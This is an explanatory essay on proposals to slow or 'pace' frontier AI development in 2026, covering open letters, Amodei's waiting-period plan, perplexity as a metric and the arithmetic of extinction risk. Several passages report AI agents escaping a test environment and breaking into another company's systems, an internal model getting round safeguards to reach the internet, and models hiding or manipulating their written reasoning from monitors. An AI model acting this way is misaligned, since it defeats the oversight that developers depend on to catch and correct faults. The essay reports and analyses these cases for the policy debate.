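# Slowing frontier AI, and whether estimates of the probability of doom are exaggerated

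## What the debate is about and how it began

Pacing the frontier means deliberately limiting how fast the most capable artificial intelligence improves, without stopping its development. The phrase became common in July 2026, when more than a thousand employees of the leading AI companies used it as the title of a letter to the United States government. Many people who favour pacing fear that advanced AI could escape human control, and some of them estimate the probability that this would cause human extinction. Their critics say these fears and estimates are exaggerated. On the day the letter came out, Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, said the discourse of rival AI companies was "overwhelmingly filled with doom", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI down*.

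### The basic ideas

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Four American companies have the largest roles in this history: OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; Google, mainly through its subsidiary Google DeepMind; and Meta, which owns Facebook.

Alignment is the degree to which an AI system pursues what its developers and users intend, and misalignment is a failure to pursue it. Nolan (2026) explained in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that a system's behaviour may diverge from its developers' intentions in ways that appear only once it has more autonomy or capability. Tests before release may therefore miss some misalignment.

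People fear losing control of AI because developers train a model instead of writing out its behaviour line by line, and so cannot tell from its design what it will do in a new situation. An unexpected fault in a weak system does little harm because someone notices and switches it off, but a system more capable than its supervisors might conceal the fault or act faster than anyone could respond.

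Recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems that build better ones in turn, would make the problem harder. It is "full" when no human takes part. Each generation might then arrive sooner than human engineers could have produced it, leaving people less time to examine one model before the next replaces it. A misaligned system in charge of that work could also pass its faults on to its successors. David Krueger, an AI researcher whom Nolan interviewed, thought it "insane" to hand over control in this way to a system that is not clearly aligned. The endpoint of the process is superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses humans at nearly all cognitive tasks.

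P(doom) is shorthand for a person's stated probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of humanity's power over its future. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field and a Nobel laureate in physics, has estimated a 10 to 20 per cent chance that advanced AI could end humanity within 30 years, a figure repeated in The Business Times' *If AI has a one-in-five chance of destroying us*. Such estimates express degrees of belief, not measured frequencies like an insurer's rate of house fires. People who give them also differ in the event, period and conditions they have in mind.

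### The appeals of 2023 and 2025

The first of the modern public appeals came from the Future of Life Institute, a think tank founded in 2014 that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies. Its *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, dated 22 March 2023, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It said the pause should be public and verifiable and include every key developer, and that governments should impose a moratorium if the laboratories could not arrange a pause quickly. Laboratories and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety protocols, audited by outsiders and strict enough to make complying systems safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". Other AI research would continue.

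The signers gave broad grounds for their request. They asked whether people should let machines flood their information channels with propaganda, whether they should automate all the jobs or develop nonhuman minds that might one day replace them, and finally whether they should risk "loss of control of our civilization". They also cited OpenAI's statement that at some point the most advanced developers might need to agree to limit the growth of the computing power they used for new models, and said that this point had come.

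Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited scientists in AI, signed the letter, as did Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the field's standard textbook. Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak also signed. By 5 May the Future of Life Institute had 27,565 signatures, and Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* later put the total above 30,000. In the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the organisers admitted that pranksters or malicious users had added false names before the list was ready to publish, and that not every signer agreed with them on everything. AI development continued after the letter. Musk founded an AI company, xAI, and by the summer of 2026 OpenAI had reached GPT-5.6.

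Two months after the pause letter, the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), dated 30 May, introduced a one-sentence statement that called reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton and Bengio signed it, as did the heads of three leading laboratories, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, but Meta's leaders did not. None of the three laboratory heads had been among the prominent signers of the March letter.

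The sentence was easier to sign because it didn't commit anyone to a policy. It also gave no probability. A signer could have thought the chance of extinction was one in a thousand or one in two, and in either case judged that it deserved the attention governments give to nuclear war. The statement is therefore good evidence that the heads of these companies publicly took the danger seriously, but no evidence of how likely they thought it was or what they would have given up to avoid it.

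In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute made a stronger demand, calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025) reported more than 700 signatories at the launch on 22 October. The Center for AI Safety soon reported over 50,000 in its newsletter.

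This time the organisers had sought signatories from well beyond computer science. Hinton, Bengio and Russell signed again, joined by Prince Harry, the conservative broadcasters Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, and a retired chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), the institute's press release, which its website now dates to 2026, also gave results from a national poll released with the statement. In the poll, 64 per cent of Americans said that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, and 5 per cent supported the existing lack of regulation. The poll came from a campaigning body, and it measures what the public wants rather than how large the danger is.

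The signers described their demand in different ways. Russell denied that it was a ban "or even a moratorium in the usual sense", and called it a proposal to require adequate safety measures. Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, objected that the statement gave no detail on how a moratorium would work and that one would be very hard to put into practice. Others, including the blogger Scott Alexander, replied that a statement of consensus prompts people to work out the details. Nine months later Ball, by then at OpenAI, signed a letter about those details.

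### "Pacing the Frontier"

Concern inside the companies had grown by then. On 4 June 2026, Anthropic became the first frontier laboratory to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) appeared on 28 July. Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organise it, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*.

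In the letter, the signers wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. They said nobody knows how much this would speed up progress, but there is "a real risk" that capabilities outrun people's ability to understand or control the systems. Society may therefore need "the option to buy time" for security measures and oversight, among other things. They argued that each company and country is under competitive pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world has no tools for slowing everyone together. They asked the US government to back work across countries on technical methods and forms of governance that would allow people "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

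That wording makes the request narrow. The signers ask one government to support an international effort to develop tools, but they don't specify what the tools would be or when anyone should use them. The tools would target the automation of AI research rather than AI as a whole.

Gold (2026) opened her CNN report, *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, by writing that staff had urged the government to slow AI down. Nolan reported more precisely that the signers were not asking any company to slow down at the moment. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told her that "they don't want a pause". They wanted to be able to slow down later, with a third party to support it.

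The number of names rose for several days. The Next Web reported 1,134 at publication, Nolan reported more than 1,200 a day later, and Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, found 1,324 on 2 August. The list's restriction to employees of frontier AI companies, many of them very senior, set it apart from those of 2023 and 2025 more than its length did. Amodei signed with four of his Anthropic co-founders. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and chief research officer, Mark Chen, also signed, as did Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, Jasjeet Sekhon. Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, signed on the same day that his chief executive complained of doom.

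The signers were a small minority of the staff at their companies. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, reproduced a tally from the evening of 28 July. It listed 546 signers at Anthropic (9.8 per cent of staff), 350 at OpenAI (3.3 per cent) and 199 at Google and its DeepMind subsidiary (1.9 per cent). The percentages are rough because the staff totals came from LinkedIn. The tally also doesn't show why the other 96 per cent didn't sign. They may have disagreed, not heard of the letter, or preferred to keep their names off it. Mowshowitz noted that xAI was conspicuously missing.

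OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter as companies. OpenAI said that AI might at some point speed up the development of new models so much that the world would need to pace it, and that it hoped to contribute to US government-led work on how to do so. Anthropic said it supported the petition and pointed to its own recent research on recursive self-improvement. Altman did not sign, according to The Standard's *AI industry slowdown may be needed after security scare, leaders warn*, though Axios reported that he told journalists OpenAI had helped to shape the wording. Meta declined to comment to CNN, and Google had not replied when Gold's article was published.

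The signers held quite different views. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "to survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race". His colleague Micah Carroll could imagine an urgent need for a coordinated slowdown, or even an indefinite ban. Danny Sawyer of Google considered deliberate pacing extremely difficult and possibly more harmful than helpful, but The Decoder reported that he signed because he preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis. Ball did not know whether slowing down would ever be necessary, but signed because he thought it negligent to have no plan for doing so.

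Outsiders objected to the letter for opposing reasons. Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, thought the appeal to Washington was disingenuous because the signers worked for the companies in question and "could just stop". Other critics suspected established firms of seeking rules that would keep out smaller competitors, an accusation The Next Web fairly described as unproven. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit whose leaders think superintelligence is likely to kill everyone, found the letter too mild. It opened by conceding that a good outcome "is not guaranteed", which he thought was a strange way to say that experts put the chance of destroying civilisation at anywhere from 2 to more than 90 per cent. He wrote that engineers who disagreed like that about a bridge would close it. Mowshowitz agreed that the letter was mild but believed this was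 deliberate, so that people could sign without endorsing a particular view of the risk.

By September, Amodei was writing that the industry "must slow the pace", according to TheWrap's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development*. That was much more than the July signers had requested.

### Two questions

The softness that annoyed Soares makes it easier to see that the public argument mixes two questions, although answering one doesn't settle the other. The first is whether anyone should slow frontier AI development. The second is whether the warnings about it, especially the estimated probabilities of extinction, exaggerate the danger.

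Laura Weidinger, a research scientist at Google, supported the letter for reasons other than extinction. She wrote that if AI will change the world as much as electricity did, people should introduce it deliberately, and that a race without assurances on governance, safety or the public interest prevents this. In her comment, she did not give a view on the extinction estimates. Someone who thinks Hinton's 10 to 20 per cent is far too high could still accept her reasoning and favour pacing because of cyberattacks, lost jobs, or the time that laws and institutions need to adapt.

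Conversely, an American official could accept Hinton's figure and oppose pacing because of the danger. She might believe that Chinese developers would not slow down in step with American ones, a worry that Axios found among US laboratories and policymakers, and that they would take less care. She might then put the chance of catastrophe at 15 per cent if American companies keep their lead and 25 per cent if they lose it, and so would oppose pacing whenever she expected it to end that lead.

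## What pacing means, and how it differs from a pause or a ban

The official's objection applies more strongly to some ways of slowing down than to others, so it matters what a proposal would slow. A company develops and releases a frontier model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict enormous amounts of text and code. Further training teaches it to follow instructions, reason and use tools. The company's staff then use it internally, often for research on its successor, and the company eventually releases it to customers. Limits on AI can apply at any of these stages.

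A pause temporarily stops one or more of the stages. In 2023, the Future of Life Institute requested a six-month pause in training, which would have left existing models in use. A ban forbids building a whole class of AI and has no end date, although its supporters may name a condition for lifting it, as the institute did in 2025. Pacing makes models improve more slowly without stopping any stage. According to ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, the most representative way to do this is to restrict what companies put into the work, such as computing power or the use of AI to automate AI research.

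Developing AI "more slowly" can still mean developing it faster than today. In a post that Mowshowitz reproduced in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Dean Ball wrote that he and most of the people he knew who signed the July 2026 letter had in mind a temporary slowdown "to a rate of progress that is still much faster than even today's rate". On this view, pacing is slow only compared with the speed AI progress would otherwise have reached, which nobody can observe. A company could therefore pace its work and still improve its models faster every year.

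### Amodei's two essays

Dario Amodei has made the most detailed proposals. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September 2026, he wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Companies would take adequate time to align and safeguard their models, and outsiders would confirm that they had done so. He thought slowing down made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about misalignment.

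Amodei's plan had three steps, which companies and governments could take out of order. In the first, each frontier company would give embedded evaluators lasting access close to that of an employee. The evaluators, who might come from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models, would report incidents and examine both the finished models and how the company trains them. The Indian Express reported that evaluators at Anthropic would have desks, access badges and company laptops. Amodei considered this access the key to verifying any promise to slow down. An outsider who sees only finished models cannot tell when a company started training them.

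In the second step, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress". Amodei warned that some of this is legally difficult and needs government support. He also thought the slowdown could last no longer than the American lead over China, in a passage quoted in Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*. In the third step, democracies would seek agreements with authoritarian governments. The Indian Express reported that he would begin with narrow ones, such as a ban on AI assistance for biological weapons, and might later seek a shared speed limit on recursive self-improvement. He considered a full global pause unlikely because governments would struggle to verify it.

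Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026) set out five principles for a law. The first would require companies to assess the risks of a new frontier model before training it or using it internally, and to disclose serious incidents (Asianet Newsable, *Anthropic Delays New AI Model Training To Boost Safety and Security*). Under the second, government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models and could block dangerous ones. The third would make embedded evaluators, which Anthropic had already begun to admit, a legal requirement. The fourth would limit the speed of recursive self-improvement.

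Amodei named the fifth principle "pacing the frontier", after the whole programme. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, it would block companies from training or deploying models that reach certain levels of capability unless safety and security had improved to match. A company that reached such a level without adequate safeguards would in effect have to pause, but the pause would apply only to that company and the models concerned, and would end when the safeguards were ready, however long that took.

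Yet in the same essay Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He gave three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes companies can build it safely. Mowshowitz wanted him to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause that included every relevant party, which would remove the first reason but leave the other two. Anthropic's call in June for a globally coordinated way to pause does not settle this, since a person can want the means to pause without wanting to use them. Amodei does not say in the essay when, if ever, he would want to use them.

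The principles also leave much to whoever writes the law. Mowshowitz supported them but suspected that a reluctant company could easily game the risk assessments. He added that the laboratories had not given evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets. Common Dreams reported a more fundamental objection from Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. They argued that nobody knows how to reliably determine a model's future dangers, so approving models one at a time might let companies carry on dangerously "with a stamp of approval". If they are right, the second and fifth principles both fail, since each depends on someone recognising when a model is safe enough.

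Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, liked the essay but distrusted its source. He pointed out that Anthropic's lobbyists had promoted only one federal bill, an industry draft from October that would have overridden certain state laws and restricted the government's power to block models. Amodei now wants the opposite on state law. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) quotes him as saying that a federal law should be "a floor rather than a ceiling". Bullock suggested writing the strong bill the essay describes and seeing whether Anthropic supports it.

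### The waiting period

Only the speed limit comes with numbers, so we can work out its effects. Suppose a company finishes training a model better than any before it. Normally, its researchers would immediately use the model to write code and run experiments for the next one. Under the proposal, they would have to wait for a set period before doing so. The delay is meant to give them time to study the model.

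Anthropic has adopted an experimental 14-day wait for each model that "advances the frontier", and Amodei said the wait could get longer over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). The law he proposes would require a wait of 60 to 90 days before a significantly more capable model could help improve future ones. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of Amodei's essay, adds that a qualified agency could extend this period and that Anthropic's own rule exempts safety work. Amodei compared the wait to a control rod, which keeps the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor from running away.

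Let W be the waiting period in days, and T the number of days a company needs to build the next model once the new one may help. The loop can then turn at most 365 / (T + W) times a year. If building took no time at all, waiting alone would cap it at about 26 cycles with a 14-day wait, 6 with a 60-day wait and 4 with a 90-day wait. Building does take time, which lowers the cap:

| Time to build the next model | No wait | 14 days | 60 days | 90 days |
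|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | no cap | 26.1 | 6.1 | 4.1 |
| 10 days | 36.5 | 15.2 | 5.2 | 3.7 |
| 30 days | 12.2 | 8.3 | 4.1 | 3.0 |
| 90 days | 4.1 | 3.5 | 2.4 | 2.0 |

If each model takes 90 days to develop, Anthropic's two-week wait would hardly matter, lowering the number of cycles from 4.1 to 3.5 a year. If AI researchers cut the work to ten days, a 90-day wait would reduce the number of cycles tenfold. The rule therefore has little effect while people still do much of the work and a large effect if automation makes the cycle very fast, which is how such a rule should work.

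A waiting period has two gaps, however. It limits how often the loop repeats but not how much the models improve each time, so four very large improvements a year would satisfy the strictest version. It also allows an older model to help build the next one while the newest model waits. The cap in the table applies only to a chain in which each model helps build its successor, so a company could train more models a year than the table allows, as long as none of them drew on a model that was still waiting.

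Andrew Yoon, head of research at the nonprofit CivAI, found the proposed waits too short. "Nothing he proposes would stop AI progress from dramatically accelerating," he said of Amodei, in remarks that Common Dreams reprinted. The arithmetic partly supports him. A company that now takes 180 days to build a model completes about two a year. Under a 90-day wait, it could approach four a year if automation made building almost instant. But a company that already builds a model in 90 days could not speed up under the same wait. Yoon also overlooked the fifth principle, under which regulators could stop a company outright. How much acceleration the whole package would allow depends on where a law set the capability thresholds, and Amodei's proposal is only an early outline.

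### The bill to ban superintelligence

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, goes further than slowing AI. It would permanently outlaw AI that surpasses human intellectual capabilities and pause advanced AI development until comprehensive federal regulations were in place. Common Dreams reported that Sanders compared merely slowing down to driving toward a cliff and easing off the accelerator instead of braking.

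The bill therefore combines a pause with a permanent ban. The pause would end once the government had written its regulations, whether or not researchers had learned to align powerful models. The ban would continue even if they had. Under Amodei's law, a company could in principle build superintelligence if it met the safety requirements at each stage. People who think a safe superintelligence is possible and valuable will see the permanent ban as a serious loss. Those who think no test could ever establish its safety will expect Amodei's stages only to delay disaster.

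On the day of Amodei's second essay, Sam Altman of OpenAI and the company's president, Greg Brockman, published *People must remain in control of the future* (2026), which proposed limits on how far superintelligence may surpass people. The proposal falls between pacing and a ban because it sets a ceiling but lets it rise as safety methods and human abilities improve. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* noted that the proposal depends on agreement between laboratories, and that it doesn't say where the first limit should be, who would verify it or what would happen to a company that broke it.

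### What the companies have delayed

So far the companies have slowed down only by their own choice. Anthropic postponed the start of pretraining for its next model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January. Amodei said the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the learned numbers that a thief would need to copy it (Landymore, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*). He said no incident had prompted the decision. Asianet Newsable reported that Anthropic had moved more than 100 additional employees to alignment, security and related work and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

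Amodei called the six-week delay substantial because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay was still in effect at the start of December, and he said Anthropic would extend it if progress by January was unsatisfactory. According to Freedom Bunker, the company has also put general releases of new frontier models on hold until it gets better at detecting misuse.

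In September one of OpenAI's internal models got round security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet. The company then suspended the training and evaluation of its most capable models to concentrate on safety. On 28 September it also halted the rollout of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its researchers raised safety concerns, as KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reported.

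Neither step kept OpenAI's models from advancing beyond that point. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes measurements the company published on 22 November, which covered GPT-6.2 and a more advanced internal model. OpenAI had either pretrained these models before the suspension or resumed within about two months. Either way, its most capable model was by then stronger than the one it had declined to release.

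### Doubtful cases

Some of these delays may not count as pacing. Pacing is deliberate, so a delay counts only if the company would otherwise have gone faster. A company might have wanted to wait anyway, perhaps because it lacked chips or feared that customers would reject a faulty product. We have only Amodei's word that Anthropic would have begun pretraining in November. WPXI reported that Anthropic's shares, which had begun trading eleven days earlier, rose 15.9 per cent on the day he announced the delay. One day's trading proves nothing about his motives, and investors may have been reacting to other news, but the rise makes it less likely that announcing the delay was a financial sacrifice.

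Even a sincere delay may not slow capabilities much. If Anthropic's engineers spend the six weeks preparing a larger or more efficient training run, the model could be as capable by the summer as it would have been without the delay. Unlike newspapers, an embedded evaluator could check the original schedule and how the engineers used the time.

*If US AI slows down* says that holding new models back from release for safety testing "isn't pacing", because capabilities grow as fast as before. By that standard, OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra was pacing only to the extent that it also kept the model out of research on its successors. Withholding a model that the company still uses internally may prevent customers from using it in cyberattacks, but it doesn't slow recursive self-improvement, which takes place inside the company. Anthropic's 14-day rule, by contrast, would count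 as pacing even if Anthropic released the model to the public on the first day, because the rule restricts only the work that makes the next model better.

### Measuring the frontier

Limiting the speed of AI development requires a way to measure it. Nathan Lambert, who writes the AI newsletter Interconnects, argued on the ChinaTalk podcast that nobody can measure the frontier, though he still preferred pacing to a pause. He has explained elsewhere why he distrusts indexes that combine many benchmarks into one score. According to 4o4 AI's summary, he thinks that how closely benchmarks match real uses changes over time, that models' rankings on them differ from how well the models work in practice, and that developers adjust training to raise the scores.

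Even when scores are honest, a benchmark can show that one model is better than another without showing how much better, because a gain of a few points may be trivial in one part of the scale and enormous in another. A law that allowed ten points of progress a year might therefore permit a dangerous increase in capability or forbid a harmless one.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has offered the most developed answer. On 22 November he proposed that companies compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If a model gives probability *p* to the token that comes next, its loss on that token is −ln *p*. Log-perplexity is the average loss over a text that the model has not seen in training, and a lower value means better prediction. A log-perplexity of 0.91 means that the model is on average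 as uncertain as if it were choosing between about 2.5 equally likely tokens.

The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* reports that GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 on OpenAI's test data and GPT-4 about 0.91. Pachocki wrote that models scoring below 0.8 showed "transformative capabilities" in cybersecurity and mathematics, and that one at about 0.76 began resolving open mathematical problems. He expects more such capabilities between 0.70 and 0.68 but doesn't know what they will be. He therefore wants developers to agree on a score that none of them will go below until they reach a stated milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. One such milestone would be a successor to today's practice of monitoring a model's written reasoning.

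Perplexity improves on a benchmark because it does not depend on someone's choice of questions, and a developer cannot easily improve its score by training for the test, provided that the test text stays out of the training data. Ajeya Cotra of METR called it a natural metric to track and set limits on. But Mowshowitz pointed out that it covers only pretraining. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little on OpenAI's own graph, although they are almost three years apart and later stages of training greatly improved the company's models in that time. A regulator tracking only perplexity would have concluded that OpenAI had made little progress.

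Comparing models from different companies is harder still. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, objected that Anthropic divides text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does, which lowers its average loss per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 100. If one company splits the passage into 100 tokens and the other into 130, their scores are 1.00 and 0.77, a gap as wide as the one between GPT-3.5 and the model that resolved the mathematical problems. Dividing the loss by the number of characters would remove that distortion. The companies would also need a common test text, and OpenAI's figures come from its private code, which outsiders cannot check. Pachocki acknowledged most of these weaknesses and proposed using perplexity alongside other measurements. Diario TI reported that Amodei welcomed the proposal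 as a step towards a common measure.

Lambert's objection counts heavily against a law that fixes a yearly rate of progress, and it also counts against pauses and bans. The pause proposed in 2023 required knowing which systems were "more powerful than GPT-4", and a court applying the Sanders-Casar bill would need to decide when an AI surpasses human intellectual capabilities. A waiting period requires much less measurement, because regulators can count the days exactly and need only judge whether a new model is better than the last, which imperfect benchmarks can often show. They would still have to decide what "significantly more capable" means. A company could avoid the wait by dividing one large improvement into several small ones and claiming that none was significant, unless the law compared each new model with the last one that had completed a waiting period.

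## The argument for slowing down, and how much risk would repay the delay

Most of the case for pacing fits into four premises:

1. AI's capabilities may soon outrun people's ability to check whether it is safe.
2. A very capable AI system could do irreversible harm if it were misaligned or if someone misused it.
3. People would use the time they gained by slowing down to make that harm less likely.
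4. The fall in risk would be worth what the delay costs.

Premise 1 could be true even if AI never sped up its own development, as long as checking gets harder. Pachocki (2026) wrote in *An Alien Mind* that it has. OpenAI learns how its models behave in unfamiliar situations mainly by reading the reasoning they write out as they work. Pachocki reported that this method is becoming less dependable, partly because newer models are better at manipulating their own reasoning and can do more without writing any down.

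Premise 2 requires only that irreversible harm is possible. In September Amodei warned that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of misaligned AI agents might be able to take over the internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. The world could recover from that, but it might not recover from an engineered pandemic. Fist and Khan of the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, raised that danger in a guest post on Noah Smith's blog. They wrote that AI models can already design working viral genomes, and that better models might help attackers before anyone could develop defences. The probability of such harm matters later, when we weigh the costs.

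Someone could accept both of these premises and still oppose pacing, because the extra time might achieve nothing or might cost too much.

### What people would do with the time

Amodei, who saw little sense in slowing down in 2023, thinks premise 3 has since become true. He compared studying the alignment of that year's models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models can act coherently in the world and deceive people, which gives researchers real misbehaviour to study. He believes that even "an extra year or two" before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, if developers spent the time on alignment. He doesn't say by how much, and researchers could study the misbehaviour for two years without finding a remedy.

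Pachocki wrote that no laboratory has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. He hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become common until the industry has shared safety standards. But his essay also gives the best reason to doubt that extra months would help, which is that alignment has usually advanced together with AI in general. For example, researchers could read a model's reasoning only after OpenAI had built models that reason in writing. If developers had paused just before that, alignment researchers could hardly have discovered one of their most useful tools during the pause. Pachocki also thinks it unlikely that anyone will soon have a satisfactory theory of how AI generalizes from its training to new situations, at least without help from more powerful AI.

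This doubt counts more against some delays than others. The philosopher Nick Bostrom expects researchers to learn fastest just after a dangerously capable system exists, when they can test it directly and use it to help with safety work. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) models this as weeks or months of very rapid progress, followed by about another year of fast progress, before the returns diminish. Bostrom assumed these stages, since nobody has such a system to study. If he is roughly right, Anthropic's 14-day wait is well timed, because researchers already have the new model. The company's six-week postponement of pretraining is less well timed, because the model they would most like to examine doesn't exist yet.

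Researchers also don't know how much work remains. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote in September that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. Pachocki hopes that automated researchers will help find a solution. If they can, a limit on automated AI research could be self-defeating, because it would also slow alignment work unless it exempted safety research, as Anthropic's rule does.

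Premise 3 is therefore plausible but unproven. Nobody has measured how much a month of alignment research lowers the chance of catastrophe, but we can calculate how large the reduction would have to be to justify the delay.

### The break-even rule

If more capable AI would save lives, delaying it would lead to more deaths. Amodei expects that AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years, and he feels the urgency because his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later.

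Suppose that a slowdown makes the benefits of AI arrive D years later and lowers the probability of catastrophe by ΔP. Let N be the world's population, and L the number of deaths that the more capable AI would prevent each year. If a catastrophe would kill everyone, the slowdown saves ΔP × N lives on average and costs D × L. Counting only people alive today, and counting each life equally, it is worthwhile if

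ΔP > D × L / N

About 60 million of the world's 8.2 billion people die each year. If AI would prevent all of these deaths, a one-year delay must lower the probability of catastrophe by about 0.7 percentage points (60 million divided by 8.2 billion) to offset them. If AI would prevent a tenth of the deaths, 0.07 points is enough.

D is often shorter than the slowdown. If companies work at half speed for a year, the benefits arrive only six months late. L should also exclude any deaths that existing models can help to prevent, since doctors and drug companies could keep using those models. A year's delay still loses a year of benefits even if clinical trials are slow, because the trials postpone the benefits whether or not developers wait.

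Even if Anthropic's six-week delay set back every benefit of AI by six weeks, lowering the risk by 0.08 percentage points would be enough to justify it. A year's delay would need to lower the risk by 0.7 points, and whether it can do so depends on how large the risk is to begin with. That reduction would remove 7 per cent of the danger if the initial risk is 10 per cent, but 70 per cent of it if the initial risk is 1 per cent. The table gives the share of the original risk that a one-year delay must remove.

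| Probability of catastrophe without the delay | If AI would prevent every death | If AI would prevent a tenth of deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | impossible | 73% |
| 1% | 73% | 7% |
| 10% | 7% | 0.7% |
| 20% | 4% | 0.4% |

At the lower end of Hinton's estimate of 10 to 20 per cent, a year of alignment research would have to remove at most one-fourteenth of the risk to justify the delay. Someone who puts the risk at one in a thousand could reasonably refuse to wait if she also believed that AI would soon end all death, because the harm from a year's delay would outweigh the benefit of removing the whole risk. If she expected only a tenth of that medical benefit, waiting would be justified only if she believed that a year of research could remove about three-quarters of the risk.

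### Life-years, future generations and discounting

The rule counts a death at 85 as equal to a death at 5. Most people who die in an ordinary year are old, whereas a catastrophe would also kill the young. Bostrom puts the average remaining life of people now alive at 40 years. If AI cured particular diseases and gave each person it saved another 10 years, counting years instead of lives would cut the threshold to a quarter of its value, or 0.18 points. If AI stopped ageing altogether, the threshold would return to about 0.7 points, because centuries of life would be at stake for both the patients it cured and the victims of a catastrophe.

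Future generations make a larger difference, because extinction would prevent them from existing, whereas a short delay would harm few of them. If we expect F future people and weight them equally with the living, the threshold becomes D × L / (N + F). With nine future people for every living one, the threshold falls tenfold, to 0.07 points a year, and with a very long future it approaches zero.

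The acceptable risk from AI would be above zero if AI could protect humanity from other catastrophes, such as a nuclear war, because people remain exposed to those while they wait. Suppose that other causes have a 0.1 per cent chance of ending humanity each year, that AI would remove this danger, and that each year of waiting cuts the risk from AI by a tenth. When the risk from AI is 10 per cent, another year of waiting lowers it by one percentage point and adds only 0.1 points of risk from other causes. Waiting stops being worthwhile when the risk from AI has fallen to about 1 per cent, because another year would then lower it by only 0.1 points. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, reasoned along these lines and was surprised by how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity. He worried that people who care only about their own survival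 would gamble more.

Discounting gives benefits and harms less weight the later they come, which pushes the risk threshold for delay back up. At 3 per cent a year, a life a century from now counts for about one-nineteenth of a life today. Many philosophers reject discounting lives this way, and whether to do it is a moral question that evidence about AI cannot settle.

### Jones on growth and extinction

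In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones asked how large a risk of extinction people should accept in return for faster growth. In his first model, AI makes the economy grow by 10 per cent a year but also brings a constant yearly chance of extinction, and people choose how many years to run it. An American values a year of life at about $250,000, roughly six times average yearly consumption. Jones showed that people should run the AI only while this ratio is lower than the growth rate divided by the yearly risk.

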